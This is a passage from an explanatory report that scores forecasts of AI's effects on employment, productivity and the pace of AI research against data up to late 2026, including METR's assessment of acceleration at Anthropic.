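| Telemarketers | 11% fewer | 51% fewer | Too high by a factor of 1.8 |
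| Computer programmers | 3% fewer | 41% fewer | Too high by a factor of 1.7 |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 13% more | 9% more | Too high by a factor of 1.04 |
| Customer service representatives | 18% more | 32% more | Too low by a factor of 1.1 |
| Interpreters and translators | 22% more | 49% more | Too low by a factor of 1.2 |
| Labourers who move goods by hand | 1% fewer | 27% more | Too low by a factor of 1.3 |
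| All the occupations called vulnerable | 7.8% more | 7.5% more | Within 0.3% |

The forecast total was almost exactly right because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. An accurate total is useful for planning a national budget but little help to someone choosing a career. Assuming that the previous decade's trend would continue would have been much more accurate for telemarketers and programmers, whose numbers had declined. It would have failed badly for translators, whose numbers had nearly tripled in that decade.

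Most of the steep declines also had little to do with AI. The bureau attributes the loss of programming jobs mainly to offshoring, and the fall in telemarketing to caller ID and do-not-call lists. A 2008 prediction that AI would eliminate half of telemarketing jobs would have had the right number but the wrong cause. The cause matters for later forecasts because do-not-call lists don't affect other occupations.

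The World Economic Forum's forecasts are harder to score. In 2018 it estimated that a shift of work from people to machines could displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million by 2022. Nobody has measured either number. Employment statistics can show that an occupation shrank, but not how many of the losses were due to machines, and the pandemic disrupted employment everywhere before the deadline. The forecast net gain of 58 million can't be checked either, because it includes only jobs displaced or created by that shift.

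### Treating a task as a job, and possibility as use

Two errors recur in these forecasts. Forecasters treated one task as if it were the whole job, and assumed that people would use AI wherever it was technically possible. A simple formula shows how much each error can matter:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = D × (1 − f × u × s)

Here D is the demand for the work divided by its earlier level, f is the task's share of the job, u is the share of that task for which people use AI, and s is the share of time AI saves when they do. The formula assumes that hours per worker stay the same and that the rest of the job grows in line with demand.

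Suppose demand rises by 25%, the task is 36% of the job, people use AI for half of it, and AI cuts the time needed by 30%. The rows below add one mistaken assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Forecast change in jobs |
|---|---|
| All four figures correct | 18% more |
| The task is the whole job | 6% more |
| People also use AI for all of it | 12.5% fewer |
| Demand also stays the same | 30% fewer |

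The forecaster in the last row has judged the technology correctly, since s is right throughout, but still predicts a large fall instead of a rise.

The most important term differs between occupations. For radiologists, f was smaller than Hinton thought. For truck drivers, f is close to 1, but u stays near zero until a vehicle can travel without anyone in the cab. Translators spend much of their time on the task that AI can do, and their customers could start using AI immediately. That slowed the growth in translators' jobs, but the number of jobs still rose between 2008 and 2018 because D increased by more than enough to offset the effect of AI.

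## Economists' forecasts of jobs and productivity since ChatGPT

Before 2022, most forecasts about occupations concerned machines that could drive, read scans or translate. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could draft a letter, write a program or answer a customer's complaint, so forecasters turned to office work. To work out which jobs a language model could affect, many of them started from a set of exposure scores that appeared a few months after ChatGPT's release.

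### How exposure scores for language models work

For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, the database of job descriptions that Frey and Osborne had used. Human raters and GPT-4 separately gave tasks one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E1 | A chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality |
| E2 | A chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of one could |
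| E0 | Neither |

The researchers then calculated three scores for each occupation:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with those labels. If a job has ten equally important tasks, two labelled E1 and four labelled E2, then α is 20%, β is 40% and ζ is 60%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of score. The most quoted finding, which uses β, is that about 19% of American workers have jobs in which at least half of the tasks are exposed. By the human ratings, the figure is 3% with α and 49% with ζ. Nearly all of the difference between those two figures depends on software that companies had yet to build.

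The labels are also uncertain. The raters knew language models well but not the jobs, and barbers received fairly high exposure scores. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed for 81% of tasks on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time needed. But each said yes for only about 15% of tasks, and assigning labels at random at that rate would have produced about 75% agreement. The correlation between their answers was only 0.22. For β, which many later studies use, it was 0.59.

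Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would adopt AI, or whether it would help workers or replace them, so nobody can score their work as an employment forecast. Researchers can still test their ranking of occupations by checking whether people in higher-scoring occupations use AI more and whether employment in those occupations has grown more slowly.

### Whether exposure predicts use

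There is indirect evidence that exposure scores reflect actual use of AI. Anthropic publishes estimates of how many conversations with its Claude models concern each occupation's tasks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations separately by those estimates and by exposure scores, and found closely matching employment patterns for young workers. That would be surprising if the two rankings had little in common.

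Exposure doesn't explain the large differences in use among people with the same job. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), an update of their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in occupations with at least one E1 task. At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained their staff, the figures were 93% and 28%.

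Daily use was four times as common at the second kind of workplace, although all these workers were in highly exposed occupations. Some of that difference may be because employers promoted chatbots where staff were already keen. Even so, a forecaster who knew only the exposure scores would have missed it. The survey left out occupations with low exposure, so it can't show how much less workers in them used AI.

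### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether exposure to AI predicts employment. They use records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release.

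Across workers of all ages, employment growth was only weakly related to AI exposure. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses due to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

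The gap widened by four percentage points in 11 months, less than the headline figures of 13% and 19% suggest. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The current 19% figure comes from a simpler measure, which would have given 15% in August 2025.

Employers mainly hired fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay hardly changed.

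Employment growth also differed by the kind of AI use. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it with Claude. In occupations where people handed tasks over more, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation. Working with Claude was not associated with slower growth for this age group, and it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. A single exposure score combines both kinds of use, which may be one reason it predicts so little for the workforce as a whole.

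### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates discourage hiring. To test this and other explanations, the researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again, allowing for other differences between them. The table shows how much more slowly, in percentage points, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed.

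| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concluded in a reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The gap has kept widening since rates peaked.

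Education is a much more serious rival explanation. Allowing for it removes half to two-thirds of the gap, and the rest is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so a bad few years for graduates would look like an effect of AI. But AI may be the reason graduates are doing badly, because it is good at the written-down knowledge that universities teach. In that case, allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is hard to explain by a slump for graduates alone.

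Firms may also have hired too many young office workers during the pandemic and then cut back. Exposed and less exposed jobs followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially around 2020. But by November 2022 the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic level relative to the others, so the later decline took them below that level. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, where complaints of over-hiring were loudest.

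The timing weakens the case that AI caused young workers' employment growth to fall behind that of older workers. The gap appeared at the beginning of 2023, yet the Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of American firms were using AI that September. Workers were using chatbots without telling their employers, and some firms may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but neither seems likely to have had much effect within a few months of ChatGPT's release. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap's widening in 2025 and 2026, when agents were spreading, than of its first appearance.

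The payroll sample is not typical of the country either, because it includes only firms that survived the whole period and few with under ten employees. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that national surveys show a smaller gap, and that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the model. Census Bureau records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

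### The Danish evidence

Exposure studies can't show whether the firms that hired fewer people were the ones using AI. To address this, Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

After two years, the estimated average effects on pay and hours were near zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for daily chatbot users. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed workers, but they were too few to affect the average.

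Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut their young staff no more than other workplaces did, which suggests that something other than AI caused the Danish decline. If the same cause operated in the United States, much of the 19% gap has little to do with AI. Chen and Stratton's study of American software firms supports this view, since employment did not change measurably after the firms adopted AI.

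The comparison could still miss a real effect. Many workers used chatbots at workplaces that did not encourage their use, so both groups of workplaces were affected to some extent. A firm that has not adopted AI may also stop recruiting because it expects to need fewer people, or because it is losing business to a competitor that has adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise such objections to all studies that compare adopters with non-adopters. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

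Reviewers have mostly been cautious. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. That is hard to dispute for the workforce as a whole. The decline for young workers in exposed jobs is well documented, but how much of it AI caused is disputed.

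### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Economists have disagreed just as much about productivity. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics that year, estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation:

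gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Of every $100 of national output, tasks exposed to AI account for $20. Automating them is profitable within ten years in only 23% of cases, which leaves $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5% of that, or $2.46. AI saves 27% of this labour cost, or 66 cents. The economy can then produce the same $100 with 66 cents less of labour and capital.

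In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The last column below shows how much of the gap each input accounts for, calculated with logarithms so that the parts add up.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of output | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
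| Share of that which is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |

Four-fifths of the disagreement is about how much work AI can do and how much of that work firms will find worth automating. Much less of it is about how much AI saves on each task, which is what most experiments measure.

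The formula covers only the automation of tasks that people already do, not new products or faster research. 第一财经's *诺贝尔经济学奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，潜在影响超过IT革命* (2026), a Chinese business news report, cites Aghion's estimate that new ideas could add at least 0.4 percentage points a year to the 0.68 points from automation.

Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 for three scenarios, in which total factor productivity rises by 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over the six years to 2030. Their modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total within six years.

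In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that widespread adoption of generative AI would raise growth in American labour productivity by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. The annual figure is more than 20 times Acemoglu's 0.07 points, but the two aren't directly comparable. His forecast is for total factor productivity, which, unlike labour productivity, doesn't rise when firms buy more equipment for each worker.

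### Checking the productivity forecasts early

Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, and national statistics could never confirm it. American productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next, so an extra 0.07 points would be too small to detect. The statistics could refute the forecast, but only if productivity rose so much that nothing but AI could explain it.

That has not happened. American productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and judge AI's contribution small so far. If the productivity gain Aghion and Bunel forecast had arrived evenly since 2024, it would have added about 1.7% by late 2026. They did not claim it would arrive evenly, and gains from new technologies seldom do.

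Executives' estimates also support Acemoglu's forecast so far. They reported to Yotzov and colleagues a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 points a year. However, they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, which would be well above the pace Acemoglu forecast.

Acemoglu's forecast already looks too low if workers' estimates of the time they save are right. In late 2024, American workers reported time savings that averaged 1.4% of all working hours. With a labour share of 53.5%, that would raise output by about 0.75% if people used all of the saved time productively, which is more than Acemoglu forecast for ten years. His forecast can therefore hold only if workers overestimate their savings or if little of the saved time turns into output. Evidence from firms suggests that both are true to some extent, but it doesn't show how large either effect is.

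Two of Acemoglu's inputs are also becoming dated. The 20% exposed share reflects what language models could do in 2023, and AI agents have since begun to finish tasks that take a person about a week. In October 2026, he acknowledged that agents had come sooner than expected but said that adoption was still slow. That concession applies to the exposed share, not the profitable share. If the exposed share had doubled to 40% and nothing else had changed, his estimate would be 1.3%, still only a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's.

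His other statements from 2026 are harder to reconcile. *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he rejected predictions of widespread automation within a few years. In a July essay, which the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 republished in translation as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he expected AI to completely take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. This is close to the 4.6% that the first two inputs of his formula give.

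Yet Newsroom America's *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) lists him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course. Tripling would bring unemployment to about 12%, but if AI replaced 5% of workers and none of them found another job, it would reach only about 9%. The summary is second-hand and may have left out a qualification, so the July figure is the better guide to his forecast.

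Forecasts of economic growth vary even more. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's that it could reach 30% or more. Moll and Imas agree with Amodei that AI's abilities will keep growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. They disagree with him about how much those abilities will raise economic growth, so better benchmark scores won't settle the argument.

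### The warning about entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This had not happened by May 2026, but the forecast remains open until May 2030.

The warning is difficult to score because "could" doesn't specify a probability and Amodei did not define an entry-level job. The unemployment figure is easier to check. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) gives the American rate as 4.0%, far below 10%. But unemployment can rise quickly. It went from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007.

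The payroll data allow a rough check of the other half of the warning. If the 11% fall in employment among young workers in the more exposed jobs continued at the same rate until May 2030, their employment would be about 22% below its level at ChatGPT's release. That is less than half the loss Amodei described, even if AI caused all of it and even though the count starts two and a half years before his warning. The direction fits his forecast, but the decline would have to accelerate sharply to reach the size he gave.

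### Counting layoffs

Employers' explanations for job cuts make AI's effect look larger. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (October 2026) reports that AI was the reason American companies had cited most often for layoffs that year. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026.

That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. If all 208,000 were still out of work, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

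The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. A company that has lost customers or hired too many people may prefer to blame AI because investors like to hear that the company is becoming more efficient. Other companies may not mention AI because they fear bad publicity. Most importantly, the count leaves out people whom firms never hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline in employment among young workers came almost entirely from reduced hiring, so even a perfect count of layoffs would miss most of the effect they suspect.

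It also leaves out jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimated that construction jobs connected with data centres were 319,000 above trend, more than all the layoffs in its count. Few of those jobs would suit a laid-off programmer, and many will end when construction finishes.

### Which forecasts look better so far

By late 2026, the economists who predicted that AI would affect the whole economy slowly had the better record. Anyone who had expected mass unemployment within a year or two of ChatGPT's release was wrong. Employment in occupations exposed to AI had held up overall, and economists saw no productivity boom they could credit to AI.

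This is weaker support for a ten-year forecast like Acemoglu's than it appears, because a small effect that stays small and a large effect that arrives late look the same in the early years. What happened up to 2026 is roughly consistent with the forecasts of Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Goldman Sachs. Goldman's ten years don't begin until adoption is widespread, so there is no fixed date by which its forecast could be proved wrong.

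The forecasts differ more about what should come next. If AI caused the young workers' decline and keeps improving, the gap should spread to people in their late twenties and thirties, and firms that adopt AI should cut hiring more than their competitors. If the cause was a bad market for graduates, the gap should shrink when hiring recovers, even as more firms adopt AI. There is faint evidence that the gap has spread to people in their late twenties. Workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed jobs were 5 to 7 percentage points behind those in the least exposed, although in one of the two samples the difference could be due to chance.

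## Forecasts of AI-driven research acceleration and the first measurements

Researchers at AI companies are among the heaviest users of AI at work. If AI speeds up their research, better models will arrive sooner, and forecasts about jobs and productivity that assume the old pace will predict changes later than they happen. For years the evidence on whether AI was speeding up this research was almost entirely forecasts and staff surveys. In November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of one company, Anthropic, and judged that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, a larger speedup than most forecasters had expected by then.

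### Faster researchers and faster progress

Research acceleration is the pace of AI progress divided by its earlier pace. Measuring it requires a unit of progress, and many forecasters use effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

E = C × M

Here E is effective compute, C is training compute and M is the combined effect of better algorithms and training methods. A method that reaches the same result with half the compute doubles M, and therefore E, even with no new chips. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers".

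C and M both grow by multiplication, so the pace of progress is how fast the logarithm of E grows. Suppose a company quadruples both in a normal year, which raises E 16-fold. The table shows what happens if software progress speeds up while training compute keeps quadrupling.

| Pace of software progress | Rise in M in a year | Rise in E in a year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4x | 16x | 1x |
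| Twice normal | 16x | 64x | 1.5x |
| Three times normal | 64x | 256x | 2x |

In this example, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double in pace. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software progress would have to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Speeding up the researchers has an even smaller effect on overall progress. Their experiments need chips, so someone who writes code twice as fast may spend longer waiting for results. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that researchers would now have to do everything about ten times as fast to double Anthropic's overall rate of progress. A forecast of a "2x speedup" could therefore mean a modest change or an enormous one, depending on whether the forecaster meant researchers, software or progress as a whole.

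### What forecasters expected

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over more and more of AI research, which leads during 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. If software and computing power contribute equally, as in the example above, overall progress would be 1.45 times as fast.

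In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, a question that is still open. The median probability was 20% among eight AI experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. The groups were too small to support much generalization about experts or superforecasters, although the gap is in the same direction as in the 2022 tournament.

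In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026, which was a target rather than a probability. It is unclear whether the company met this target, partly because people can reasonably disagree about what an intern does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how much its staff use AI agents, how they divide their time, how many experiments they run and how capable its models are, but none of these measures settles whether an agent does an intern's job.

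One outside test suggests that AI agents were still poor at inventing methods on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which agents tried to match a training technique from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but at best they achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique. Few interns could invent something comparable either, so OpenAI could have met its target even if its agents were bad at inventing methods.

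Other forecasters expected a small effect in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x that year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

The AI Futures Project checks its scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If events that the scenario spreads over 12 months take 18 months, the pace is 67%. For the predictions it could quantify, the group found that events in 2025 had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

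The errors went in both directions. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The group graded its own forecast, so how it arrived at 65% matters. It averaged within categories first, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it considers those less informative than the others. That is a sensible reason, and the method also produced a lower score than direct averaging would have.

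The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is scored. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it had shown readers, because the published graph contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fair measure of the published forecast, although 1.04 is a better guide to whether the group's reasoning was sound.

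AI's effect on research was well behind the forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. By the time of the revision, METR had published a trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The group mentions the trial but doesn't give it as the reason for the revision.

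In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecasts. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in scoring, since the group had dropped several older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. AI's contribution to research still lagged well behind most of the other measures. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model the group published that month gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

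### What METR could see at Anthropic

About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR did not request or receive access to use them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

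Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check the main conclusion without it. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might have reached a different figure.

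There were also some ordinary threats to METR's independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that companies may give it less access in future if it criticises their redactions.

### From benchmark scores to "about twice as fast"

The main public evidence comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and from AECI, Anthropic's own version of it. If capabilities grow exponentially at a constant rate, the index rises in a straight line, so a steeper line means faster progress.

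In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onward as it had from March 2024 until then.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same, with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Judgement of most of METR's team | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

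The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The range from 1.1x to 2.9x comes from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its later progress looks faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparisons with their models misleading. The available evidence doesn't show which is right.

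The acceleration is the ratio of the recent slope to the earlier one, so it depends on both. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026). Dividing by the acceleration of 1.9x gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. If that earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 18 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.6x.

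A single jump could also look like a change of slope. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was much better than the models before it, possibly because it was bigger. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace, but thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule this out. There could also have been both a jump and a faster trend. When dprkay allowed for a jump, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 to 1.69 times the earlier one, depending on when the faster trend began, which would be a large acceleration.

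Even the highest figures in the table are about one type of capability. METR's judgement applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal and grade the result. AP (2026) summarized the finding in one sentence, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and omitted this limit. Progress on open-ended work could be slower, and METR considers the connection between the two kinds of work uncertain.

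### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration at the time of its assessment. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the change began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase above 1x, its contribution is about 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) using the measured figure of 1.9x, or 1.8x using the rounded figure of 2x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use 1.7x in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an article for the AI Futures Project.

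The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed with one another. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because coding each could take a day or two, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to METR, AI mostly helps people do research and cannot yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

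A more serious objection is that a similar acceleration has happened before without AI's help. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have done much of the research. Anthropic's scores did not speed up like this until late 2025. Its acceleration may therefore come from the same improvement in training methods, made a year later, in which case AI assistance would explain much less than 80% of it.

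METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with this. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since. OpenAI's faster trend stayed roughly straight after 2024, so a new training method can apparently sustain a higher pace for some time, rather than causing only a brief burst of progress. METR may have had good evidence against this explanation in the material that Anthropic removed. Without that evidence, the finding that progress sped up is considerably better supported than the finding that AI was the main cause.

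### What the companies themselves reported

Anthropic had published more cautious assessments earlier in the year. In February it argued, largely from a survey of 16 staff, that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

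In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR saw a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

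Anthropic's August statement and METR's November judgement were therefore much closer than they sounded. A reader who took "not yet twice as fast" to mean 1.3x would have had good reason to be surprised in November, but a reader of the private version would not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

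Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

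By the end of November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

Both statements can be true. AI could be helping with most of the research even if the company's index rose at its usual rate, particularly if progress would otherwise have slowed. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of the latest models, which the October figures might not have covered. But he gave no number, and releasing models more often doesn't mean they improve faster, since a company can spread the same progress over more releases. The October report is better evidence because it rests on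 a measurement, though Google DeepMind did the measuring itself.

If both companies measured their progress correctly, the acceleration was not yet industry-wide. This would fit nostalgebraist's explanation, in which companies speed up at different times as they adopt the same training methods. It would also fit METR's, if Anthropic had better AI tools or used them more. But the two companies used different indices, which could account for part of the difference.

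### A trial that compared two models

METR also tested researchers' speed directly in a pilot experiment it published on 30 November. It randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) run as fast as possible. METR reports that the Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed multiplier of 1.8x.

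Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than a survey, and fixing the task prevents task substitution. The task also resembles real AI research more closely than most benchmarks do, because people and AI worked on it together.

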